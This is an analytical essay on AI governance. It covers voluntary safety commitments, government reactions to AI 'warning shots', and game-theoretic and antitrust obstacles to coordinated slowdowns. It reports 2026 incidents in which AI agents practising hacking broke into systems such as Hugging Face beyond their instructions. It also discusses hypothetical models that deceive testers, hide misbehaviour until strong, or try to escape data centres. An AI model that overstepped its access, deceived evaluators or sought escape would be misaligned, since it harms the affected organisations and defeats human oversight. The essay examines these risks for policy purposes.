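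1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord is more specific than many of the 2023 commitments, because anyone can tell whether a company has an outside auditor or a board committee. But the standard that the auditors and committees should apply is vague. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise of "robust internal controls", and two reasonable auditors could easily disagree about what is robust. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have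 no common auditor or testing method. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

Complying will take some money and staff time. It could cost far more if an auditor found a serious problem and the company had to delay a product to fix it, but none of the four layers requires the company to pause in the meantime. Outsiders may also learn little, because the auditors report to the board committee and none of the layers includes a promise to publish the results.

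Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which may matter a good deal to one that depends on government goodwill. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators who have access much like that of employees. This fits the accord's requirement for outside assessment, but he had already promised it in an essay earlier in September, so it can't be credited to the accord. In October, Anthropic also promised to publish proposals by January 15, 2027 on how fast AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework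 by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That promise will be easy to check, but it won't show whether the other five signatories are keeping the accord.

### Did the promises change anything?

The best argument for voluntary promises is that they changed what companies did and later what the law required. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies also introduced classifiers like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the voluntary frameworks helped shape these laws. Anthropic's pledge may therefore have been useful even though the company didn't keep it.

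A law that requires a company to follow its own safety framework is only as demanding as that framework. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* similarly argued that Anthropic was the first company to change its policy so that following it no longer meant binding itself to commitments. Other companies could do the same, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse.

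Pessimists can also argue that companies keep their promises only while doing so is cheap. Anthropic's account of its policy supports this view, probably more than it intended. The company says it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs" but that this might not be true of higher levels, and it changed the policy before reaching them. The White House scores show a similar pattern, with high marks for reporting what models can do and low marks for expensive security, though secrecy may explain some of the low marks.

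However, the ASL-3 work took a sustained effort across the company, and its classifiers sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. The evidence suggests that a voluntary promise can get a company to accept moderate burdens, but it gives much less reason to expect a company to give up its lead. Karnofsky himself did not believe that a policy like this would make any leading AI company unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. People who were counting on companies to stop at a danger threshold without a legal requirement can no longer cite the best-known example of a company that had promised to do so.

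## Whether governments and the public respond to warnings in time

People who don't trust AI companies to stop on their own may still expect governments to stop them. Laws on dangerous technologies have often followed accidents, so this hope depends largely on how people would react to an AI accident that did serious harm without being fatal. Optimists expect it to frighten voters and politicians into making AI safe. Many pessimists expect people to argue about what happened, pass a law that doesn't address the cause, and continue developing AI as before.

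### Warning shots and fire alarms

A warning shot is a harmful event that people survive and that gives them evidence of a larger danger. A fire alarm, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's sense, is a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger, so people no longer fear looking foolish.

Yudkowsky based his argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) on a psychology experiment. In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so they all saw only calm faces.

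Yudkowsky argued that there would never be a fire alarm for AGI, because the evidence was "always going to be arguable". A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false, but people leave the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

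The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical example of a warning shot. A gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been a fire alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow. People never agreed on this or any other sign, and AI passed one proposed milestone after another without any of them serving as a fire alarm.

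How much people learn from a warning also depends on how they have prepared for it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that ChatGPT was a warning shot for her because she had already worked out what a talking computer would imply. She thought several earlier warning shots had failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening.

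### Why optimists expect a strong response

Stefan Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for the habit of predicting disasters as if nobody will try to prevent them. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he gave as examples Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because they stored dates badly. He thought people had this bias partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how others will react to it. He also thought they confused predictions with warnings. "There will be a disaster unless we act" is a warning, and it can be correct even if the disaster never comes.

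Schubert claimed only that this bias was a reason to worry somewhat less. Readers offered counterexamples, including the First World War, which began after a month of visible crisis, and the financial crash of 2008. One pointed out that nobody had collected a representative sample of such predictions, so a list of averted disasters proves little. Schubert then listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

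- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is uncertain or hard to observe, as he thought might be true of AGI.
- It is less pressing to voters than their everyday concerns.
- Conflict or free-riding prevents people from acting together.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than they thought.

AI could meet all five conditions, so a pessimist can accept that sleepwalk bias is common and still think AI is an exception.

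Matthew Barnett applied a similar argument to AI in November 2023, objecting to stories in which humanity ignores the danger until it is too late. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and many leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. All this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless, so Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI grew more powerful.

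He gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, a regulator might require developers to question a model under many different conditions or check its answers with a separate lie detector. He worried more that governments would regulate badly than that they would do nothing.

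### The argument in five premises

The optimists' case needs all of the following to be true.

1. AI does visible harm before it does irreversible harm.
2. People notice the harm and take it as a sign of worse to come.
3. They identify the right cause.
4. Governments aim their response at that cause.
5. The response takes effect in time.

Suppose each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. But there may be more than one warning, and with three independent warnings, the chance that at least one leads to an adequate response is about 70%. Extra warnings help much less if the same weakness, such as a deadlocked legislature, would spoil the response every time.

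### Will the harm come early enough, and will people notice?

The best defence of the first premise is that progress will be gradual, as Shah expects. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes how systems well short of superhuman ability would transform the economy and society, so everything would be "really weird" before any danger of extinction. Barnett contrasted this with a scenario Yudkowsky sketched in 2011, in which a small team in a basement suddenly creates a superintelligence. In that scenario, nobody outside the team would have anything to react to. The AI industry of 2026 looks very different, with enormous data centres and widely used products.

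The main objection is that a system too weak to take over might behave well until it is strong enough, a possibility Shah acknowledges. People might then see plenty of early harm from clumsy, less dangerous failures but no example of the kind that matters most.

For the second premise, Barnett quoted Schubert on a story in which an AI tries to escape from its data centre and the public forgets the attempt as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible because people understand oil spills and don't expect each one to be worse than the last, whereas AI is new, poorly understood and more powerful every year. Polls now support him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans polled in September thought AI was developing too fast.

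But the students in the smoky room also noticed the smoke, and a minister might likewise be privately alarmed and still wait for others to speak first. The public also can't respond to harm it hasn't heard about, and in 2026 it learned of several break-ins only because the companies searched their own records.

### Will people blame the right cause and deal with it?

In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong contributor defended something close to the third premise. The contributor argued that if a model clearly tried to subvert security measures, in a way that made sense only as an attempt to escape, few people could blame anything but the model's own aims. The contributor did not claim that anyone was likely to catch a model doing this, and thought milder cases would probably not convince people.

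The 2026 break-ins seem to be one of these milder cases. Andrew Ferguson heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), he told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. He is partly right, because developers had told the agents to practise hacking, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Making companies pay for the damage might be enough if careless instructions were the whole problem, but better instructions won't solve it if the models tend to look for ways around their limits.

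Barnett defended the fourth premise by arguing that governments often listen to experts and change their rules as evidence accumulates. If researchers showed repeatedly that models could deceive their testers, he expected regulators to respond to that particular problem. He admitted that legislators can get technology badly wrong, citing a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even for legal purposes.

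Nate Soares of MIRI made the strongest objection in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021 he had urged people who worried about AI to treat Covid-19 as a practice run by trying to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous to study them. A ban should have been far easier to achieve than restraints on AI, because the research had few supporters and often depended on public money, while AI has huge economic interests behind it. A pandemic had also just killed millions of people, yet Soares thought that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

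Soares's test was harder than it looks, because nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory. The pandemic was therefore an ambiguous warning about gain-of-function research, and the failure may be a failure of the third premise as much as the fourth. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This went some way towards what Soares wanted, but it came more than five years after the pandemic began and fell far short of a worldwide ban.

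One reader replied that governments had acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, prepared for the year 2000 problem, and paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. Another reader defended Soares by arguing that AGI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. This defence depends on a technical belief about how hard it is to make AI safe. Someone who thinks it will be fairly easy can expect an ordinary government response to be enough, and can find these examples quite encouraging.

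A warning can also make matters worse. An AI that broke into a rival state's military networks would show how dangerous the technology was, but would also show generals that it could be useful to them.

### What people concluded from Covid-19

Covid-19 seems most relevant to the fifth premise, that the response will be fast enough. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, compared the pandemic with a slow AI takeoff in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She used Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A takeoff this slow should give people time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that institutions had the same three advantages in the pandemic and that most wasted them.

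Governments had dealt with SARS, but the lessons did not transfer well to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the disease spread in China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or prepare enough tests. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. Krakovna noted that people who played down the danger seemed prudent while those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking, much like Yudkowsky's point about smoke. She concluded that without better institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

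Rohin Shah thought the comparison with the pandemic was weaker than this. Most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but he expected to have years to deal with AI. Developers could also fix a fault seen in a weak AI system before they built a stronger one, whereas people can't prevent new viruses and have to limit the damage afterwards. He also argued that the pandemic created many new problems, while the causes of dangerous behaviour in AI would stay much the same as systems improved.

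Another commenter answered that the worst failures had involved simple problems that experts already understood. Shah agreed that this weakened his argument about new problems, but he kept his other two arguments. He also admitted that AI might never produce a crisis like March 2020, when everybody suddenly saw that they had to act. Having years to respond might then help less than expected, because governments could spend those years waiting.

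Covid-19 vaccines are the best example for optimists about government responses. Britain authorised the first fully trialled vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments had ordered huge numbers of doses before they knew which vaccines would work. This shows that institutions can move fast once they accept a danger. But drug companies made money by solving the problem, and researchers had been developing the underlying methods for decades. Restraining AI would mean asking companies to give up income, and nobody yet has a proven method for making superhuman systems safe.

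Institutions also improved a little with practice. According to a later comment on Krakovna's post, governments generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, though some banned travel after the variant was already spreading at home. If AI accidents happen often enough and resemble one another, regulators might improve in the same way.

### What happened to Barnett's forecast

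Trump revoked Biden's executive order, Barnett's leading example, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do so alone because Congress had never made the order law.

Federal policy then moved further from what Barnett had expected. Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trump tried again in December 2025 with an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

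But state legislatures considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law, according to a trade group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. The count covers AI legislation of every kind, so it is weak evidence of protection against catastrophe, but it does suggest that people are paying attention to AI.

In a 2023 reply to Barnett that now looks perceptive, a commenter argued that the measures he cited came about because people worried about AI had worked hard for them, and that the effort should continue. Others answered that China had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and that the EU had drafted its AI Act, without much influence from such people. Both sides have some support. Governments regulate AI for many reasons, but a rule aimed at catastrophe can disappear quickly when its supporters lose an election.

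Barnett correctly predicted that the public would pay attention, but he was too confident that this attention would steadily lead to rules. His forecast about tests for deception still has eight years to run. In his defence, he had always said he was predicting the direction of policy as AI became more powerful, not claiming that the rules of 2023 were good enough.

### Rules and inquiries that came before the break-ins

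A series of accidents in the summer of 2026 tested the five premises. Legislators had written several of the rules in place by December before anyone knew about the break-ins, so those rules can't count as a response.

In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI. The California and New York laws, at least, support Schubert's view that people sometimes act before a disaster.

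The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the law had set that date two years earlier. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU had begun work on this delay before the break-ins.

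The main federal bill had similar timing. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

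The origin of the FTC's investigation is less clear. On 30 September, one day after the White House accord, the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Infobae traces the investigation to the incidents reported since July. CBS News reported only that it had begun during the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). But *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) dates its start to before OpenAI's disclosure. If so, the break-ins can't have prompted the investigation, though they clearly affected it later.

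### What governments did after the break-ins

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it required Anthropic executives to testify. Reuters called the investigation the first official US enforcement action over runaway AI agents. A task force set up by Trump and co-led by Ferguson also ordered AI companies to report security incidents immediately. Infobae reports that both companies had been slow to report some incidents, a problem the order directly addresses.

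The FTC may be poorly suited to the larger problem of stopping models from escaping human control. It can address that problem only indirectly, by enforcing a law against unfair and deceptive business practices such as misleading customers. It has also included METR in the investigation, although METR was one of the outside groups that helped establish what had happened. By early November the agency had taken no legal action against either company.

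Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September. He and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy also have a bill that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several other proposals that closely fit the summer's events, including one for federal standards on the secure use of AI agents. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a much more drastic bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public.

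The incidents also seem to have changed the FRONTIER Act in November. Its first version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. Trahan released an outline of a revision that would let stronger state laws stand. The revision would also require more incident reporting and new audits when companies use AI to build better AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Members of both parties in the House also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI failures as they happen and advise Congress.

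In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord he signed with the companies that month was voluntary.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for details of the break-ins. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that it may open formal cases in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. The AI Act makes some exceptions for research, but the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks. The Commission could respond to the incidents quickly because the law already existed. A state or national law passed before the next accident would also allow a quick response, which is a good argument for preparing rules early even if they are imperfect.

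### Attention, aim and speed

In one exit poll from the November midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Democrats, who had promised more regulation, won both houses.

Voters' concerns were not necessarily about losing control of AI. They passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that deals partly with data centres' effect on electricity prices. Limits on data centres might slow AI down a little, but they would not reveal whether a model was deceiving its testers. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many people voted because of safety. Pessimists can reasonably take this as evidence against the fourth premise.

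Congress had not passed a law on the safety of advanced models by early December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. AP found no clear consensus on what such a law should contain. The new Congress meets in January, and Trump can veto what it passes. Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so overriding a veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted. Some Republicans support slowing AI down. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, said she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier.

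Four months is quick for a legislature, since campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major reform, according to a reader with policy experience who spoke to Soares. But less than four months after its disclosure, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who objected to blocking state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If he is right, a response can be fast by political standards and still arrive too late.

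So far, the companies have reacted faster than governments. In 2022, another reader suggested to Soares that a warning shot might make the leading laboratories slow down even if policy never changed. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work within weeks of disclosing the break-ins. Their leaders don't seem to think this is enough. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November both cited their recent pauses while calling for tighter controls on advanced AI.

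## Whether rival companies can agree to slow down

AI companies that want to slow down could agree to do so together, without waiting for a law, so that none of them would fall behind by being careful. People often dismiss this idea by saying that coordination is hard, but they could mean either that a company would race even if it were certain its rivals would pause, or that it would gladly pause if it could be sure they would too. Much of the dispute is about which of these situations AI developers are in.

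### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. A company that pauses while the other races gets 0. We have yet to specify what a company gets if it races while the other pauses.

If the lone racer gets 5, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whether the other pauses (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both paused.

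If the lone racer gets only 3, the companies are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. That name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. Each company now does better by pausing if the other pauses, and by racing if the other races. If q is the chance that the other pauses, pausing is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Pausing is better when q is above 2/3. Two companies that each put the chance at 60% will both race, even though each would prefer that both pause.

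| A company's choice | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in the dilemma with a fine of 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Someone who thinks whoever builds advanced AI first will dominate the world will expect a payoff nearer 5, while someone who thinks the winner of a rushed race would probably be destroyed by its own system will expect 3 or much less. Which game the companies are in is therefore partly a technical question.

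### What trust, checking and penalties can do

Trust is enough for rival companies to slow down if they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to slow down as long as the other does. It doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company does better by racing even if it fully trusts its rival to slow down.

A penalty can turn the dilemma into an assurance game. A fine of 1.5 on a lone racer cuts its payoff from 5 to 3.5. If q is the chance that the other company pauses, racing is then worth 3.5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 1.5q, and pausing is better when q is above 80%. A company that is confident enough that the other will pause now has reason to pause too, but one that puts the chance at 70% will still race. A fine of more than 2 on everyone who races, alone or not, would make pausing better whatever the other company did.

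A lone racer is also fined only if inspectors catch it. If they catch it 80% of the time, the expected fine is 1.2, and a company needs to be about 91% sure that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. If they catch it less than two-thirds of the time, the expected fine is below 1 and the companies are back in the dilemma.

Checking also lets a company see quickly that its rival is racing, so it can resume racing before it has lost everything. Suppose this raises the lone pauser's payoff from 0 to 1. In the assurance game, pausing is then better when q is above 1/2, rather than 2/3. In the dilemma without fines, the higher payoff doesn't change the outcome.

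Companies also deal with each other more than once. Suppose both agree to pause, and each will race forever if the other breaks the agreement. In the dilemma, a company that cheats gains 1 now (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). A company gains nothing overall by cheating if each round matters at least a third as much as the one before it. Dasdan accepts that repetition can sustain cooperation in theory, but argues that the players must be patient, see what the others do and never reach a last round. He thinks AI development doesn't meet these conditions. He is right if one company could gain a decisive lead, because nobody could punish it afterwards. If AI improves gradually, the companies will have many more rounds to consider.

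### More than two companies

The trust needed rises quickly with the number of companies. Suppose five companies are in the assurance game and the pause fails if any one of them races. Each company then needs all four others to hold back. If they decide independently, it has to be about 90% sure of each one to be about 2/3 sure of all four, since 0.9^4 is about 2/3. In the dilemma with the fine, it has to be about 95% sure of each. A joint announcement or a shared inspector would help by making the companies' decisions less independent.

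Dasdan, drawing on older work in game theory, adds that each company's restraint does less good in a larger group, while the temptation to race stays the same. But he also mentions the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities could manage shared resources such as fisheries if they were small, had clear boundaries, monitored one another and punished violations in proportion to their seriousness. The leading AI developers are few, but they have been much worse at monitoring one another.

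The companies are also unequal. A joint pause keeps the leader in front, so a company in fifth place may value it at 2.5 instead of 4. If racing alone is worth 3 to both companies, the follower does better by racing whatever the leader does, while the leader would pause if it trusted the follower to do the same. One company can therefore be in an assurance game while its rival is in something like a prisoner's dilemma.

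### The pessimists' essay

Pessimists about coordination often cite *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander. He used Moloch, a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, as a name for competition that forces everyone to give up things they value.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Every other farmer has the same reason to switch his off, so they can all end up back at zero even though none of them wants a dirty lake.

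Alexander thought the same pattern explained arms races, corruption and much else. When competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, those who sacrifice it push out those who don't. He listed coordination, spare resources and physical limits among the things that hold this process back, but he expected new technology to weaken most of them. His argument implies that replacing reckless AI executives with careful ones won't help for long, because the careful ones will lose their companies' lead or their jobs.

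However, the fish farmer example is designed to be a prisoner's dilemma. Switching off his filter costs a farmer only $1 in pollution. If switching it off also carried a fair chance of poisoning him, most farmers would leave their filters on once they understood the risk. Alexander's examples also mostly show failures, so we can't learn from them how often groups in this position manage to cooperate.

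### The case for trying

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down. Many had spent years on the technical problem while treating any attempt to slow progress as hopeless or extreme, and she thought they had hardly examined whether it was.

She disputed that AI development must be an arms race, partly because companies have selfish reasons to hold back if winning would probably be fatal, a point Shah also made. She used several payoff tables to show how much the right choice depends on the danger and on the amount of safety work a leader could do with its lead. She also argued that people who assume there is a race may bring one about.

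Grace also argued that coordination doesn't need something like a world government, because people coordinate all the time through norms, professional opinion and ordinary regulation. She listed valuable technologies that societies had held back, including nuclear power, human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering. The closest case to a pact between rivals came in 1974, when biologists agreed to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after a conference at Asilomar, California, set safety rules.

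This is good evidence that restraint is possible, but fairly weak evidence that AI companies can arrange it themselves. In Grace's other cases, restraint came mostly from governments or public hostility, and the biologists gave up some months of research rather than billions of dollars of income. Appeals to AI companies already had a poor record when she wrote, and another failed in 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures but no company paused.

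Amodei believes the sceptics of 2023 were right at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that nobody could then say what they would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two would be very useful now, because current models misbehave in ways worth studying.

### What the companies said in 2026

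In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause, but only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead points out that this was unusual for a company whose main product would be affected.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By early August it had 1,324, according to Willison. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies.

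The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to use if slowing down ever became necessary. The letter did not call for a pause, so companies could endorse it without interrupting training.

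The signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took this as a sign of a prisoner's dilemma, but a company that slows down alone also does badly in an assurance game. To tell which game the companies are in, we would need to know what a company would do if it were sure that the others would stop.

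Anthropic's June statement is weak evidence that the company is in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It describes how a company in an assurance game would behave, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to make the same statement, because it gains if its rivals believe it and pause. The amount a company spends on making its promises checkable is better evidence.

This is where Amodei's September essay went further. It proposed three steps:

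1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like that of employees, so they can check whether it does what it claims.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The second step depended on other companies, and the third on other states. Amodei's order makes sense in game-theory terms because a later agreement would need the checking that the evaluators provide.

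Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would take on such evaluators too (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). His pledge came after Anthropic's but had no public condition attached, and it covered only the first step. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold what they built from the public. That is a different proposal, which would not address accidents inside a company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

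Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited Meta's delay of a model as an example of what one company could do. If every company would delay a dangerous model on its own, they would not need to coordinate. But Meta was also behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Alberto thought the other companies would struggle to catch up with those two, and a company in that position has the least to gain from a joint slowdown. Some Meta employees had signed the July letter.

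The same reasoning makes the leading companies' enthusiasm for slowing down look less generous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's account of the race to the bottom but noted that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

### Whether competitors may legally agree

Antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they trusted each other. The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between companies under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks very much like one of these, since the companies would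 be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that the law is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead acknowledges that judges might treat a catastrophic risk to the public more sympathetically, but a company would have to risk years of lawsuits and triple damages to find out.

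He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the problem is solved. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk but also little reason to expect that all will stop. If they sign a contract, the legal risk is much greater. A middle version, in which each company deals separately with a common auditor, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

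Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also be evidence of an unlawful agreement between the companies. The law may therefore prevent rivals from imposing on each other the fine that turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar objection. The Indian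 Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* includes both statements. It also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and that the companies had already been doing so for weeks.

Lehane and Amodei may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement by the FTC and the Justice Department lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. It suggests that sharing information about flaws in AI models could work in much the same way. The article doesn't settle whether companies may agree on release dates or the pace of development.

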